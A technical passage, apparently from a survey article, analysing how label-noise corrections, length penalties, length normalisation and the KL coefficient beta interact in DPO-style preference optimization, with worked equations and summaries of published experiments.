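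| Margin | DPO | Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.625 |
| 2.2 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 4 | 0.018 | −0.082 | 0.143 |
| 6 | 0.002 | −0.098 | 0.127 |

At a margin of 4, DPO's gradient on a preference pair is close to zero. Robust DPO's gradient is about eight times as large and still increases the margin, while label smoothing reduces the margin.

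Robust DPO is still unbiased over many noisy labels of one comparison, because flipped labels are rarer but have larger gradient weights. At a wide margin, nine correct labels have a weight of about 0.125 each, and one flipped label cancels them with a weight of about 1.125 in the opposite direction.

However, most datasets have only one label per pair, so the cancellation has to happen between different pairs. This works only to the extent that the policy treats those pairs alike. A large model can memorise individual labels and keep lowering the loss by widening the margin in the labelled direction, on both correct and flipped pairs.

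The correction also requires more data. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that robust DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, which is 1.6 times at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times at 40%. At a flip rate of 10%, random flips give the push on a pair a standard deviation of 0.30 under DPO, 0.375 under robust DPO and 0.24 under label smoothing. *Enhancing Language Model Alignment* (Huang, Sharma and Mao, 2024) describes smoothing as a trade-off in which more smoothing makes the gradient steadier but more biased, and at a rate of 0.5 the loss no longer depends on the label.

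Label smoothing and robust DPO therefore have opposite effects on overoptimization. If everyone truly prefers one answer and 10% of the votes are flipped, the margin that minimizes the loss is 2.20 under plain DPO, 1.52 under label smoothing, and infinite under robust DPO. An infinite margin is the right fit to a unanimous preference. But the policy can only widen the margin by moving further from the reference model, and if the preference itself is flawed, robust DPO removes the limit that the noise had accidentally placed on that movement.

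Tests of noise corrections on their own don't show how much this matters. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs, 40% of them flipped. After 1,000 steps with the flipped labels, robust DPO had an average reward of 0.99, compared with 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for label smoothing. DPO with clean labels also had an average reward of 0.99. The extra push did no visible damage, but this test was unlikely to reveal overoptimization because the same sentiment classifier produced both the labels and the final score.

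Other studies are less favourable to both corrections. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) found that its own losses did better than robust DPO, even though robust DPO was given the true flip rate. *ROPO* found that neither correction reliably reduced the harm from noise. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), a version of label smoothing that uses a separate soft label for each pair won 73.4% of comparisons at a flip rate of 10%, while DPO won 83.0%. At 30% the figures were 70.6% and 79.6%.

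### Adding a length penalty

Write $\Delta u$ for the log-ratio of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and $\Delta L$ for the difference in their lengths, counted the same way. R-DPO's margin is $m = \beta\,\Delta u + \alpha\,\Delta L$. Label smoothing sets a target for the whole of $m$, so the part that the policy controls has the target

$$\beta\,\Delta u^* = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} - \alpha\,\Delta L$$

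With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the target depends heavily on length:

| Chosen answer compared with rejected | Target for $\beta\,\Delta u$ | Target for $\Delta u$ at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens shorter | 4.20 | 42 |
| Same length | 2.20 | 22 |
| 200 tokens longer | 0.20 | 2 |
| 300 tokens longer | −0.80 | −8 |

In the last row, the policy is trained against the label. At the target, it gives the rejected answer a higher probability relative to the chosen one than the reference model does.

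This outcome is defensible if the longer answer is only 2.2 better, because a penalty of 0.01 per token subtracts 3.0 for 300 extra tokens. But the 2.2 comes from a guess about how reliable the labels are, and the combined loss uses it as the largest quality difference that any pair can have. An answer that is 300 tokens longer because it alone contains the correct proof gets the same 2.2 as one that is slightly more polite.

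Plain DPO with a length penalty has no such fixed target. If every label on a pair points the same way, $\ell(m)$ keeps falling as $\Delta u$ grows, whatever the value of $\alpha\,\Delta L$. The penalty slows training on long winners without ever reversing it. If the votes are split, with a share $q$ for the longer answer, there is a target at

$$\beta\,\Delta u^* = \log\frac{q}{1-q} - \alpha\,\Delta L$$

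but it moves with the votes. An answer that is 300 tokens longer and wins 99% of them keeps a positive target of 1.60. Under label smoothing, even a unanimous vote leaves it at −0.80.

#### The effect at the first training step

Real training runs usually stop well before the policy reaches its target. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) therefore analyses models after a limited number of steps, when the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value.

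The reversal doesn't depend on reaching the target, though. At the start of training, $\Delta u$ is zero, so the margin is $\alpha\,\Delta L$, which gives the weights directly. The next table again uses $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Its last row replaces DPO's logistic loss with the sigmoid loss $\sigma(-m)$, one of the two losses that *On Symmetric Losses* tested on language models.

| Loss with a length penalty | 300 tokens shorter | 200 shorter | Same length | 200 longer | 300 longer |
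|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-DPO | 0.953 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.047 |
| With label smoothing | 0.853 | 0.781 | 0.400 | 0.019 | −0.053 |
| With robust DPO | 1.078 | 1.006 | 0.625 | 0.244 | 0.172 |
| With the sigmoid loss | 0.045 | 0.105 | 0.250 | 0.105 | 0.045 |

(The columns give the length of the chosen answer compared with the rejected one.)

If label smoothing is combined with R-DPO's length penalty, the first update on a pair whose winner is 300 tokens longer pushes the model towards the loser. Robust DPO never reverses the update, but it weakens the length penalty on individual labels. R-DPO alone weights a winner that is 300 tokens shorter 20 times as heavily as one that is 300 tokens longer, and adding robust DPO reduces that ratio to about 6.

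That dilution disappears when averaged over random flips. Suppose the better answer in a pair is 300 tokens longer, and one label in ten is flipped. Each correct label has a weight of 0.172 towards the longer answer, and each flipped label has a weight of 1.078 away from it. The average is 0.047 towards the longer answer, the same as R-DPO's weight with clean labels. This works because flipping a label reverses the length term along with the rest of the margin. So under random flips, adding robust DPO to R-DPO is no reason to change $\alpha$. The guarantee fails when the errors favour longer answers, and robust DPO lengthened answers in the CNRPO experiments.

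The sigmoid loss works less well with a length penalty. It is one of the symmetric losses, which are robust to random flips because $\ell(m) + \ell(-m)$ is constant. If a share $q$ of the votes goes to the longer answer, the average sigmoid loss is $(2q-1)\,\sigma(-m)$ plus a constant, and it keeps falling as $m$ grows whenever $q$ is above one half. The best policy on that pair therefore favours the majority's choice without limit, even after a finite length penalty is subtracted. The penalty only reduces the influence of pairs with large length differences, whichever answer won.

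Dr. DPO, another robust method, has a similar problem. As *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* explains, Dr. DPO weights each pair by $e^{-\ell/\beta'}$, so pairs with a high loss count for less. A length penalty raises the loss on short winners, so Dr. DPO gives less weight to the pairs that the penalty is supposed to emphasise. When $\beta'$ is 1, Dr. DPO's weight becomes $\sigma(m)$, and multiplying it by R-DPO's weight $\sigma(-m)$ gives the same symmetric pattern as the sigmoid loss.

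#### The length at which training turns against the label

Setting the smoothing target to zero gives the length difference beyond which the label loses:

$$\Delta L_0 = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The threshold doesn't depend on $\beta$, so changing $\beta$ doesn't help. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the threshold is 294 tokens for a smoothing rate of 0.05, 220 for 0.1 and 139 for 0.2.

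Whether this matters depends on the data. Park and colleagues used a penalty of $\alpha = 0.01$ on Anthropic's dialogue data, which would put the threshold at about 220 tokens with a smoothing rate of 0.1. Answer lengths in that data have a standard deviation of about 74 tokens, so few winners would be that much longer than the loser. For Reddit summaries they tried penalties as high as 0.2 and 0.5. At the same smoothing rate, a penalty of 0.2 puts the threshold at 11 tokens. Summary lengths have a standard deviation of about 14 tokens, so if the two lengths in a pair were independent, the winner would be more than 11 tokens longer in roughly a third of all pairs. Park and colleagues did not use label smoothing, so their own runs did not have this problem.

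A practitioner can count the affected pairs before training. If there are more than a handful, the simplest remedy is to reduce $\alpha$ or the smoothing rate.

The smoothing rate could also vary between pairs. Huang and colleagues estimate it during training from how often the model's predictions at each level of confidence disagree with the labels. At the minimum of their loss, a pair on which 99% of people agree would have a target margin of 3.90, and one on which 70% agree would have a target of 0.32. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the thresholds would be 390 and 32 tokens, so a long answer would still be preferred after the penalty if it is clearly better, but not if the choice was close. Huang and colleagues tested the method on models with 7 and 15 billion parameters, without a length term. Anyone adding one would need to compute the model's confidence from $\beta\,\Delta u$ alone, because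 otherwise a large length difference would count as confidence.

### Adding length normalisation

Length normalisation replaces $\Delta u$ with a difference of averages, $m = \beta\,\big[u(y_w)/|y_w| - u(y_l)/|y_l|\big]$. When both answers have $L$ tokens, this is the DPO margin with $\beta/L$ in place of $\beta$. The smoothing target then allows a total log-ratio gap of

$$\Delta u^* = \frac{L}{\beta}\,\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

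The next table applies this to two 200-token answers at a smoothing rate of 0.1. Gaps are in nats, the units of natural-log probability.

| Loss | Beta | Total gap at the target | Gap per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | 22 | 0.11 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 220 | 1.10 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 2 | 220 | 1.10 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 10 | 44 | 0.22 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 20 | 22 | 0.11 |

Switching from DPO at a beta of 0.1 to length-normalised DPO at a beta of 2, without changing the smoothing rate, makes the limit ten times looser. At a gap of 1.1 nats per token, the ratio of the average token's probability in the chosen answer to that in the rejected answer is about three times as high under the policy as under the reference model. Few fine-tuning runs are likely to go that far. In those that don't, label smoothing would still weaken every update by 0.1, but it would no longer cap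 the gap.

The looser limit comes from the choice of beta, and normalisation can also come with a tighter limit. *RainbowPO* used a beta of 0.01 for DPO and 10 for its length-normalised version. With those values, the limit on 200-token answers would shrink from 220 nats to 44.

Restoring the original limit by changing only the smoothing rate would leave the labels with almost no influence. To bring the 220 nats back to 22 at a beta of 2, the target margin would have to fall to 0.22, which takes a smoothing rate of 0.445. Beta and the smoothing rate therefore have to be tuned together whenever the length correction changes. A sensible starting point is to keep the smoothing rate that fits the labels and multiply the old beta by the typical answer length, which gives a beta of 20 here.

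Length normalisation fixes the limit per token, so no single beta matches the limit of unnormalised DPO at every answer length. With a beta of 20, the normalised limit is 5.5 nats for 50-token answers and 88 nats for 800-token answers, while unnormalised DPO with a beta of 0.1 has a limit of 22 nats for both. Robust DPO has no such limit on a single pair, with or without normalisation, so there is no limit for normalisation to loosen, though beta still needs tuning for other reasons.

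SimPO subtracts a fixed amount $\gamma$ from the margin, so the loss term for the reversed label should swap the two answers and still subtract $\gamma$. If $d$ is the scaled difference in average log-probability, the correct reversed term is $\ell(-d-\gamma)$, but code that only flips the sign of the margin would compute $\ell(-d+\gamma)$. Under label smoothing the mistake is minor. With $\gamma$ at 0.5 and a smoothing rate of 0.1, it moves the target for $d$ from 2.63 to 2.70. The mistake matters more under robust DPO, because it breaks the cancellation that makes the loss unbiased. SimPO also has no reference model, so even a correct target limits the policy's own log-probabilities and does not directly constrain drift.

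#### When normalisation suits the labels

Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, gives a reason to expect normalisation to help with length-biased labels. If a model labels the pairs and its reward for an answer is the answer's length times some underlying quality per token, dividing by length recovers that quality. Malladi presents this as intuition for one situation, worked out backwards from an existing method, and not as a general claim.

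If the assumption does hold, it makes noise correction harder. Suppose two answers of equal length differ in quality by 0.01 per token. With 20 tokens each, the labelling model's reward gap is 0.2 and the better answer wins 55% of the time. With 400 tokens each, the gap is 4 and it wins 98% of the time. Normalisation gives both pairs the same gap of 0.01, but the short pair's label is nearly random and the long pair's is nearly certain, so one smoothing rate can't fit both. A practitioner could estimate the rate separately for short and long pairs, for example from how often the labelling model changes its choice when the two answers are swapped.

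### Experiments that combine the corrections

The two-by-two design comes from Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*. They trained four models with DPO, with SimPO, and with a noise-corrected version of each. They call the noise correction "rDPO", but their formulas, including the one in their list of training objectives, are those of label smoothing. So the experiment probably tests label smoothing, which leaves the unbiased loss untested with a length correction.

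A reward model labeled the preference pairs, following Meng and colleagues' recipe. Sun and colleagues flipped no labels in this part, so the only label noise comes from the reward model's errors. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the interaction calculated from them.

| Model | DPO | DPO, smoothed | SimPO | SimPO, smoothed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 46.8% | 47.8% | 54.3% | 53.0% | −2.3 |
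| Mistral-7B | 22.5% | 23.7% | 29.3% | 28.9% | −1.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.8% | 68.2% | 70.9% | 71.6% | +0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.3% | 34.1% | 33.3% | 38.8% | +3.7 |

Smoothing helped DPO slightly on all four models. With SimPO, it helped on two and hurt on two, and the four interactions average almost zero. Sun and colleagues report standard errors of 1.2 to 1.5 points for AlpacaEval 2, so each interaction has a standard error of roughly 2.5 to 3 points if the errors are independent. Chance could explain all four interactions, even without variation between training runs.

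Qwen's large positive value probably comes more from a weak SimPO run than from label smoothing. SimPO beat DPO by only 1 point on that model and had a lower raw win rate (28.2% against 31.8%). Sun and colleagues' own method raised SimPO's length-controlled score on Qwen by 5.7 points, nearly the same as smoothing's 5.5, most likely because the SimPO baseline had room to improve.

The results differ on Arena-Hard. For Llama, smoothing added 1.7 points to DPO and 5.0 to SimPO, an interaction of +3.3. For Gemma, it lowered DPO by 1.2 and raised SimPO by 3.3, an interaction of +4.5. For Mistral, the interaction is +1.1 or +2.3, because the paper reports two different scores for smoothed DPO. Meng and colleagues warn that Arena-Hard may favour longer answers because it has no length penalty, so smoothing might have raised SimPO's scores by making its answers longer, undoing part of the length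 correction. But the raw AlpacaEval win rates don't adjust for length either, and they fell for Llama and Mistral when smoothing was added to SimPO, which is evidence against this explanation. The main results don't include answer lengths, which would have settled the question.

#### With flipped labels

Sun and colleagues also flipped 10% and 20% of the labels at random, using Mistral-7B:

| Labels flipped | SimPO | SimPO, smoothed | Effect of smoothing |
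|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 29.3% | 28.9% | −0.4 |
| 10% | 26.2% | 27.1% | +0.9 |
| 20% | 24.5% | 25.8% | +1.3 |

The benefit of smoothing grows with the noise, as expected, but at 20% noise it recovered only 1.3 of the 4.8 points that SimPO had lost. Differences this small are within the benchmark's error. DPO was also never run with flipped labels, so two of the four models needed to test for an interaction are missing in the setting where noise correction matters most.

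#### Margins that vary between pairs

Sun and colleagues' method, γ-PO, replaces SimPO's fixed $\gamma$ with one that depends on the pair. The required margin is larger for pairs that the policy already separates widely and smaller for close pairs. They show that this behaves approximately like label smoothing with a higher rate on close pairs. On widely separated pairs, it does the reverse of ordinary smoothing, because it requires an even wider margin where smoothing would stop widening it.

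The noise correction raised the length-controlled win rate in all eight comparisons. The gains on DPO and SimPO were 1.0 and 1.1 points for Llama, 1.3 and 1.9 for Mistral, 2.8 and 1.1 for Gemma, and 2.1 and 5.7 for Qwen. Leaving Qwen aside, the differences between the SimPO and DPO gains are +0.1, +0.6 and −1.7 points, which is consistent with the two fixes having additive effects. The study offers some evidence that a noise correction can keep its benefit under SimPO, but it can't show whether length normalisation is responsible, since SimPO differs from DPO in other ways.

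*CompassDPO* (2026), which first appeared in March 2026 as wDPO, likewise uses the DPO margin to steer training when comparisons are unreliable, but for safety data. Anyone who adds a length penalty to such a method has to decide whether to include it in the margin that steers training. If it is included, a winner that is 300 tokens longer than the loser starts with a margin of 3 at an $\alpha$ of 0.01, and the method may treat the pair as one the policy has already learned with confidence.

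#### The missing test of smoothing with a length penalty

The prediction that smoothing and R-DPO together train against some labels would be easy to test. The test needs four models (DPO, DPO with smoothing, R-DPO, and R-DPO with smoothing) and a held-out set of pairs whose correct order is known, sorted by length difference. With a smoothing rate of 0.1 and an $\alpha$ of 0.01, the combined model should do worse than R-DPO alone at ranking pairs whose better answer is more than 220 tokens longer, and the gap should be smaller on pairs of similar length. The gap might not show up in an overall win rate, because pairs of the first kind are rare in most datasets. If it doesn't appear even on those pairs, the most likely reason is that what the policy learns from other pairs outweighs the updates against the labels, an effect that the algebra for a single pair leaves out.

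## Length correction and the limit on drift from the reference model

Raising beta is the usual guard against overoptimization in DPO. A larger beta limits every kind of drift from the reference model, so it should also reduce how much answers lengthen.

The exact solution of the training objective gives little support to that hope. Suppose the learned reward is an answer's quality $q$ plus a bonus of $b$ for each token. The best policy then satisfies

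$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} = \frac{q(y) + b\,|y|}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

With $b = 0.005$ and a beta of 0.1, one extra unit of quality raises an answer's log-probability by 10 nats, and 100 extra tokens raise it by 5. With a beta of 0.5, the increases are 2 nats and 1 nat. Answers lengthen less under the larger beta only because the policy changes less in every respect, and 100 extra tokens still count for half as much as one unit of quality.

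Real training runs stop short of this solution, and in experiments length gained influence as the limit tightened.

### Overoptimization with and without a length penalty

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for overoptimization in methods that have no separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of beta and three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC, which stops increasing a pair's margin once it reaches 1). GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones.

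Under all three losses, win rates rose with drift and then fell. Models with the weakest limits did best after about a quarter of the data, then got worse as their KL divergence kept growing. The smallest model drifted furthest, and its win rate declined almost at once. Models trained with IPO, whose squared loss gives the margin a finite target, drifted less at the same beta and showed little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters. Each win rate comes from 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 points, but the rise and fall appeared across losses and model sizes, and again with a Gemma model on Anthropic's dialogue data.

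Rafailov and colleagues then added R-DPO's length term to the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The term changed how much win rate the model gained for a given amount of drift, but the win rate still peaked and then fell, and they suggest that the correction "might even exacerbate" the problem. R-DPO had higher length-adjusted win rates than plain DPO, but it did worse in what they call "the lower KL constraint region", which probably means under tight limits on drift, although elsewhere they use almost the same words for weak ones.

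If it does mean tight limits on drift, GPT-4's bias toward longer answers could be part of the reason. A policy kept close to the reference model may gain most easily by writing slightly longer answers, and the length term removes that gain. The comparison covers only one model size and one loss, so it is much weaker evidence than the rise and fall.

### Why length might matter more under a tight limit

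To see how far length explained what each policy had learned, Rafailov and colleagues sampled answers to held-out prompts and fitted

$$\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} = \hat\gamma\,|y| + \epsilon$$

for every model size and checkpoint. Length explained more of the variation in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones. At every size, it also explained more when the policy had a smaller KL budget.

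One hypothesis is that a model relies on simple features when its capacity is limited, either because it is small or because a large beta keeps it close to the reference model. Length is one of the simplest features. If so, a larger beta would reduce the growth in length but make length a larger part of what the policy learns.

Some correlation with length is built into the measurement because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, but this part should shrink as the limit on drift tightens. When drift is small, a token's average log-ratio on the policy's own answers is about half the variance of that log-ratio. If the log-ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1 per token, the total for a 40-token summary has an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.63, so chance variation hides any trend with length. With a standard deviation of 0.5 per token, the total has an average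 of 5 and a standard deviation of 3.2, and the trend is easy to see. The measured correlation instead grew as the limit tightened, which makes the hypothesis more credible.

Alternatively, policies may learn length first. The regressions include checkpoints from partway through training, and an early checkpoint has drifted little regardless of its beta. Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty acts like early stopping is consistent with this explanation, although it comes from reinforcement learning.

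One test would train one policy on all its data with a large beta, train another with a small beta until it reaches the same KL divergence, and compare how much of each policy's reward length explains. If limited capacity is the cause, length should explain more of the first policy's reward, because only that policy was tightly limited in how far it could drift from the reference model. If length explains both rewards equally well, the order in which the policy learns features is a sufficient explanation. Another test would use data in which two features, such as length and agreement with the original Reddit post, predict the labels equally well, and track which one the policy learns as beta and model size change. Rafailov and colleagues ran neither test.

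### Why correcting length does not stop overoptimization

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. Rafailov and colleagues point out that splitting the probability evenly between A and B minimizes the DPO loss, but so does moving nearly all of it to C, as long as A and B remain equally likely. This happens because the loss depends only on A's probability relative to B's. C never appeared in the data and may be nonsense.

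A length term changes the target difference between the log-ratios of A and B. If A is 100 tokens longer than B, then with an $\alpha$ of 0.01 and a $\beta$ of 0.1 the target puts A's log-ratio 10 nats below B's. Neither this term nor dividing by length limits C's log-ratio, so either correction can remove a preference for the longer of two answers while the policy drifts towards answers that nobody compared.

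Rafailov and colleagues argue that a small beta adds to the danger. In their token-level analysis, the implied value of a half-written answer is a soft maximum over the possible next tokens. As beta shrinks, this approaches the value of the single best-looking token, which the data may contain no information about.

### Dividing by length instead of subtracting a penalty

Results for length-normalised DPO look better at first. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024) trained Phi-3 Medium on one set of safety comparisons and tested it on prompts from another. It searched over settings for each method and used a reward model to score the answers. The table converts the paper's percentage changes into absolute figures for the best run of each method and adds the KL divergence per token.

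| Method | Tokens per answer | KL divergence | KL per token | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 119.8 | 55.0 | 0.46 | 60.7% |
| Length-normalised DPO | 100.8 | 40.7 | 0.40 | 62.0% |
| SimPO | 92.4 | 43.6 | 0.47 | 63.7% |

Length-normalised DPO produced answers 15.9% shorter than DPO's, and its KL divergence from the reference model was 26.0% lower, with a slightly higher win rate. But this KL divergence is a sum over tokens, so shorter answers lower it even if the policy drifts just as far per token. Per token, the reduction was about 12%. SimPO, which has no reference model, drifted slightly more per token than DPO.

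In direct comparisons, the best DPO and length-normalised runs were practically tied, at 49.0% to 49.5%. DPO had the lower KL divergence among the top tenth of runs, but Ahrabian and colleagues attribute this to many DPO runs failing to learn much, so low drift is not always a good sign. Comparing only the best runs also cannot show whether the length-normalised version avoids the rise and fall seen with R-DPO, so the two studies may both be right.

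The two corrections probably affect drift differently. R-DPO mostly shifts weight from pairs with longer winners to pairs with shorter ones. At the first step, with an $\alpha$ of 0.01, a pair whose winner is 100 tokens longer has a weight of 0.27, and one whose winner is 100 tokens shorter has a weight of 0.73. The average is 0.5, the same as in plain DPO. Within a pair, every token still gets the same size of push.

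Length normalisation divides each token's contribution to the training update by the length of its answer. This limits change in long answers, where drift can accumulate over the most tokens.

Drift still depends on beta. Ahrabian and colleagues tried betas from 1.0 to 3.5 for the normalised loss and from 0.01 to 0.5 for plain DPO. If the training answers had about 100 tokens, the normalised range is equivalent to 0.01 to 0.035 in plain DPO. A higher effective beta could then explain the normalised loss's lower drift only if the best DPO run used 0.01, the smallest value in its grid.

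### Keeping probability on the training answers

Normalisation does nothing to stop both answers from losing probability. If every token in both answers becomes less likely by the same factor, the two averages fall equally and the margin stays the same. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, presented at ICML 2026, addresses this with the term that distinguishes N-DPO from other length-normalised losses:

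$$\lambda\,\big(\log S - \log S_{\text{ref}}\big)^2, \qquad S = \pi(y_w|x)^{1/|y_w|} + \pi(y_l|x)^{1/|y_l|}$$

$S_{\text{ref}}$ is the same sum for the reference model, and the weight $\lambda$ is one more setting to tune. If both answers lose 0.5 nats of log-probability per token, the normalised margin does not change, but this term adds $0.25\lambda$ to the loss. In the example with three answers, the term would penalise the move to C.

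With Llama-3.1-8B, N-DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 25.0%, compared with 21.7% for DPO. Its average on seven tests of knowledge and common sense rose by 3.0 points from the starting model, while DPO's fell by 3.3. Adding the same term to SimPO gave mixed results. On Llama, it improved scores on the knowledge tests but lowered the win rate by 1.2 points. On OLMo-7B, it raised the win rate from 5.2% to 8.7% but increased a small loss on the knowledge tests to 4.8 points.

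The same paper found that a few tokens account for much of the lost probability. In Llama answers after DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5 nats, but the token with the largest drop in an answer had typically lost about 10 nats. Average drift can therefore be modest even when individual tokens' log-probabilities have changed greatly.

In a second 2026 method, *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues give each token of the rejected answer a penalty weight between 0 and 1. The weight is low when penalising the token would undo what the policy learns from chosen answers, as is often the case for a correct calculation in an otherwise wrong solution. They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 209,000 pairs and varied beta from 0.2 down to 0.002. Plain DPO did best near 0.02, and at 0.002 the model had lost nearly all its ability. The weighted version kept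 improving as beta fell and averaged 47.8% on 11 benchmarks at 0.002, compared with 39.9% for the starting model.

Much of that stability did not depend on choosing the right tokens. When Dutulescu and colleagues gave every rejected token the same weight of 0.489, the average at a beta of 0.002 was still 45.7%. The formula suggests why. The margin becomes

$$m = \beta\,\big[u(y_w) - 0.489\,u(y_l)\big]$$

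so if both log-ratios fall by 10 nats, the margin drops by $5.1\beta$, whereas in plain DPO it would not change. The smaller weight makes it costly for both answers to fall together, much as N-DPO's extra term does. The benchmarks cover mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering, so the result concerns drift and says little about length bias.

### How small beta can be

In an earlier sweep, plain DPO worked best with a beta well below the usual 0.1. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback with different betas and compared their length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2. The best betas were 0.01 and 0.02, and both models scored much worse at 0.005. Smaller betas also produced more tokens with extreme changes in probability.

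Fresh data may allow a still smaller beta. In online DPO, the policy generates new answers during training and a judge turns them into new pairs. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that the smallest beta it tried, 0.002, gave the highest peak rating from a separate judge that stands in for true quality, at 1,122 compared with 357 for a beta of 0.1. One likely reason is that answers such as C get compared once the policy starts to write them. The KL measurements were smoothed before they were saved, and the paper warns against using them to infer a safe level of drift.

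Win rates and benchmark averages can miss other damage. In *The Alignment Paradox* (September 2026), Huang, Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on 3,000 preference pairs, asked it 22,267 factual questions and counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers to which the model gave an average probability of at least 0.95 per token. Loosening the limit on drift by lowering beta from 0.20 to 0.05 raised confident errors from 1,595 to 1,701 and reduced accuracy from 47.4% to 46.8%. The paper's two counts for DPO at a beta of 0.10 differ by only 11 (1,630 and 1,641), so the increase of 106 is probably more than variation between runs. Repeating the data did far more harm, with 2,409 confident errors after eight passes at the default beta of 0.10.

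Huang and colleagues also tried a cap on the margin, set lower where the reference model is uncertain. With the cap, the count stayed between 1,591 and 1,599 at all three betas. The formula doesn't fully explain this, because a margin of 3 allows a log-ratio gap of 60 nats at a beta of 0.05 and only 15 at 0.20. If R-DPO is added, its length term should use up part of the cap, as it does with the target in label smoothing.

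SimPO did worst in the same study's comparison of methods, with 1,687 confident errors and 45.4% accuracy. SimPO also differs from DPO in other ways, so the result is not evidence against length normalisation itself.

| Training | Betas tried | Best beta | Measure | Below the best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Mistral-7B | 0.1 to 0.005 | 0.01 | Length-controlled win rate | Falls from 16.3% to 12.4% at 0.005 |
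| DPO, Tulu-2-7B | 0.1 to 0.005 | 0.02 | Length-controlled win rate | Falls at 0.01; output degenerates at 0.005 |
| DPO, OLMo 3 7B | 0.2 to 0.002 | About 0.02 | Average of 11 benchmarks | Collapses by 0.002 |
| The same with token weights | 0.2 to 0.002 | 0.002 | Average of 11 benchmarks | Not tried |
| Online DPO | 0.1 to 0.002 | 0.002 | Rating by a separate judge | Not tried |
| DPO, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.20 to 0.05 | 0.20 | Confident factual errors | Errors increase |

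None of these sweeps varied a length correction together with beta. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a team that changed both kinds of setting while building a language model for company use. DPO had lengthened the model's answers from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens on a Russian benchmark, and rebalancing the pairs towards shorter winners had hardly helped. The team switched to GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to a prompt relative to one another, and added a length penalty and a stronger KL penalty. Answers shrank to 1,220 tokens, and the score rose from 85.1 under DPO to 86.0. Without runs that add each penalty alone, it is unclear whether the KL penalty contributed to the shorter answers.

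### Choosing beta after adding a length correction

A beta tuned before adding a length correction is only a starting point for retuning. For length normalisation, one can multiply the old value by the typical answer length, the same adjustment that keeps a smoothing target in place. Published values vary too much to copy. *Limite 1B*, a technical report from November 2026, used a beta of 5 for length-normalised DPO, while *RainbowPO* used 10 and Ahrabian and colleagues searched between 1.0 and 3.5.

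*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* raised beta to 2.0 when it added normalisation, and scores still fell. Normalisation might have caused the drop, or 2.0 might have been the wrong value, so testing one adjusted value of beta is not enough to tell.

Normalisation also makes the effective beta smaller for pairs of long answers. *SP²DPO* (2026) argues that beta should vary with the meaning and reliability of each preference. Length is at best a rough guide to either, so anyone running a sweep should check results separately for short and long answers.

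With R-DPO, the old beta is a better first guess because the margin keeps its scale. But if length accounts for more of the learned reward when the limit on drift is tight, an $\alpha$ that suits a beta of 0.05 will be too weak at 0.5. $\alpha$ and beta therefore need to be tuned together. *Reward Bias Substitution* adds that the best beta depends strongly on how reliable the labels are, so filtering the data is another reason to repeat the sweep.

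A practical sweep might use five values of beta, each about twice the last, with and without the length correction. Each run should save several checkpoints, because the best one may come early. For every checkpoint, the practitioner samples answers to held-out prompts, estimates the KL divergence by averaging $\log\pi - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over those answers, and plots their quality against this estimate.

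Methods should be compared at equal drift. Suppose that at a beta of 0.05, plain DPO wins 60% of comparisons with a KL divergence of 50, and R-DPO wins 58% with a KL divergence of 25. If plain DPO at a beta of 0.1 also has a KL divergence of 25 but wins only 55%, the length term lowers the win rate by 2 points at equal beta but raises it by 3 points at equal drift. Whether the term prevents overoptimization depends on whether R-DPO's win rate still falls as drift increases further.

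Total KL divergence favours the model that writes less, so it helps to compare models by KL divergence per token as well. If a length correction performs better at equal total drift but not at equal drift per token, its advantage may come from spreading the same drift over fewer tokens.

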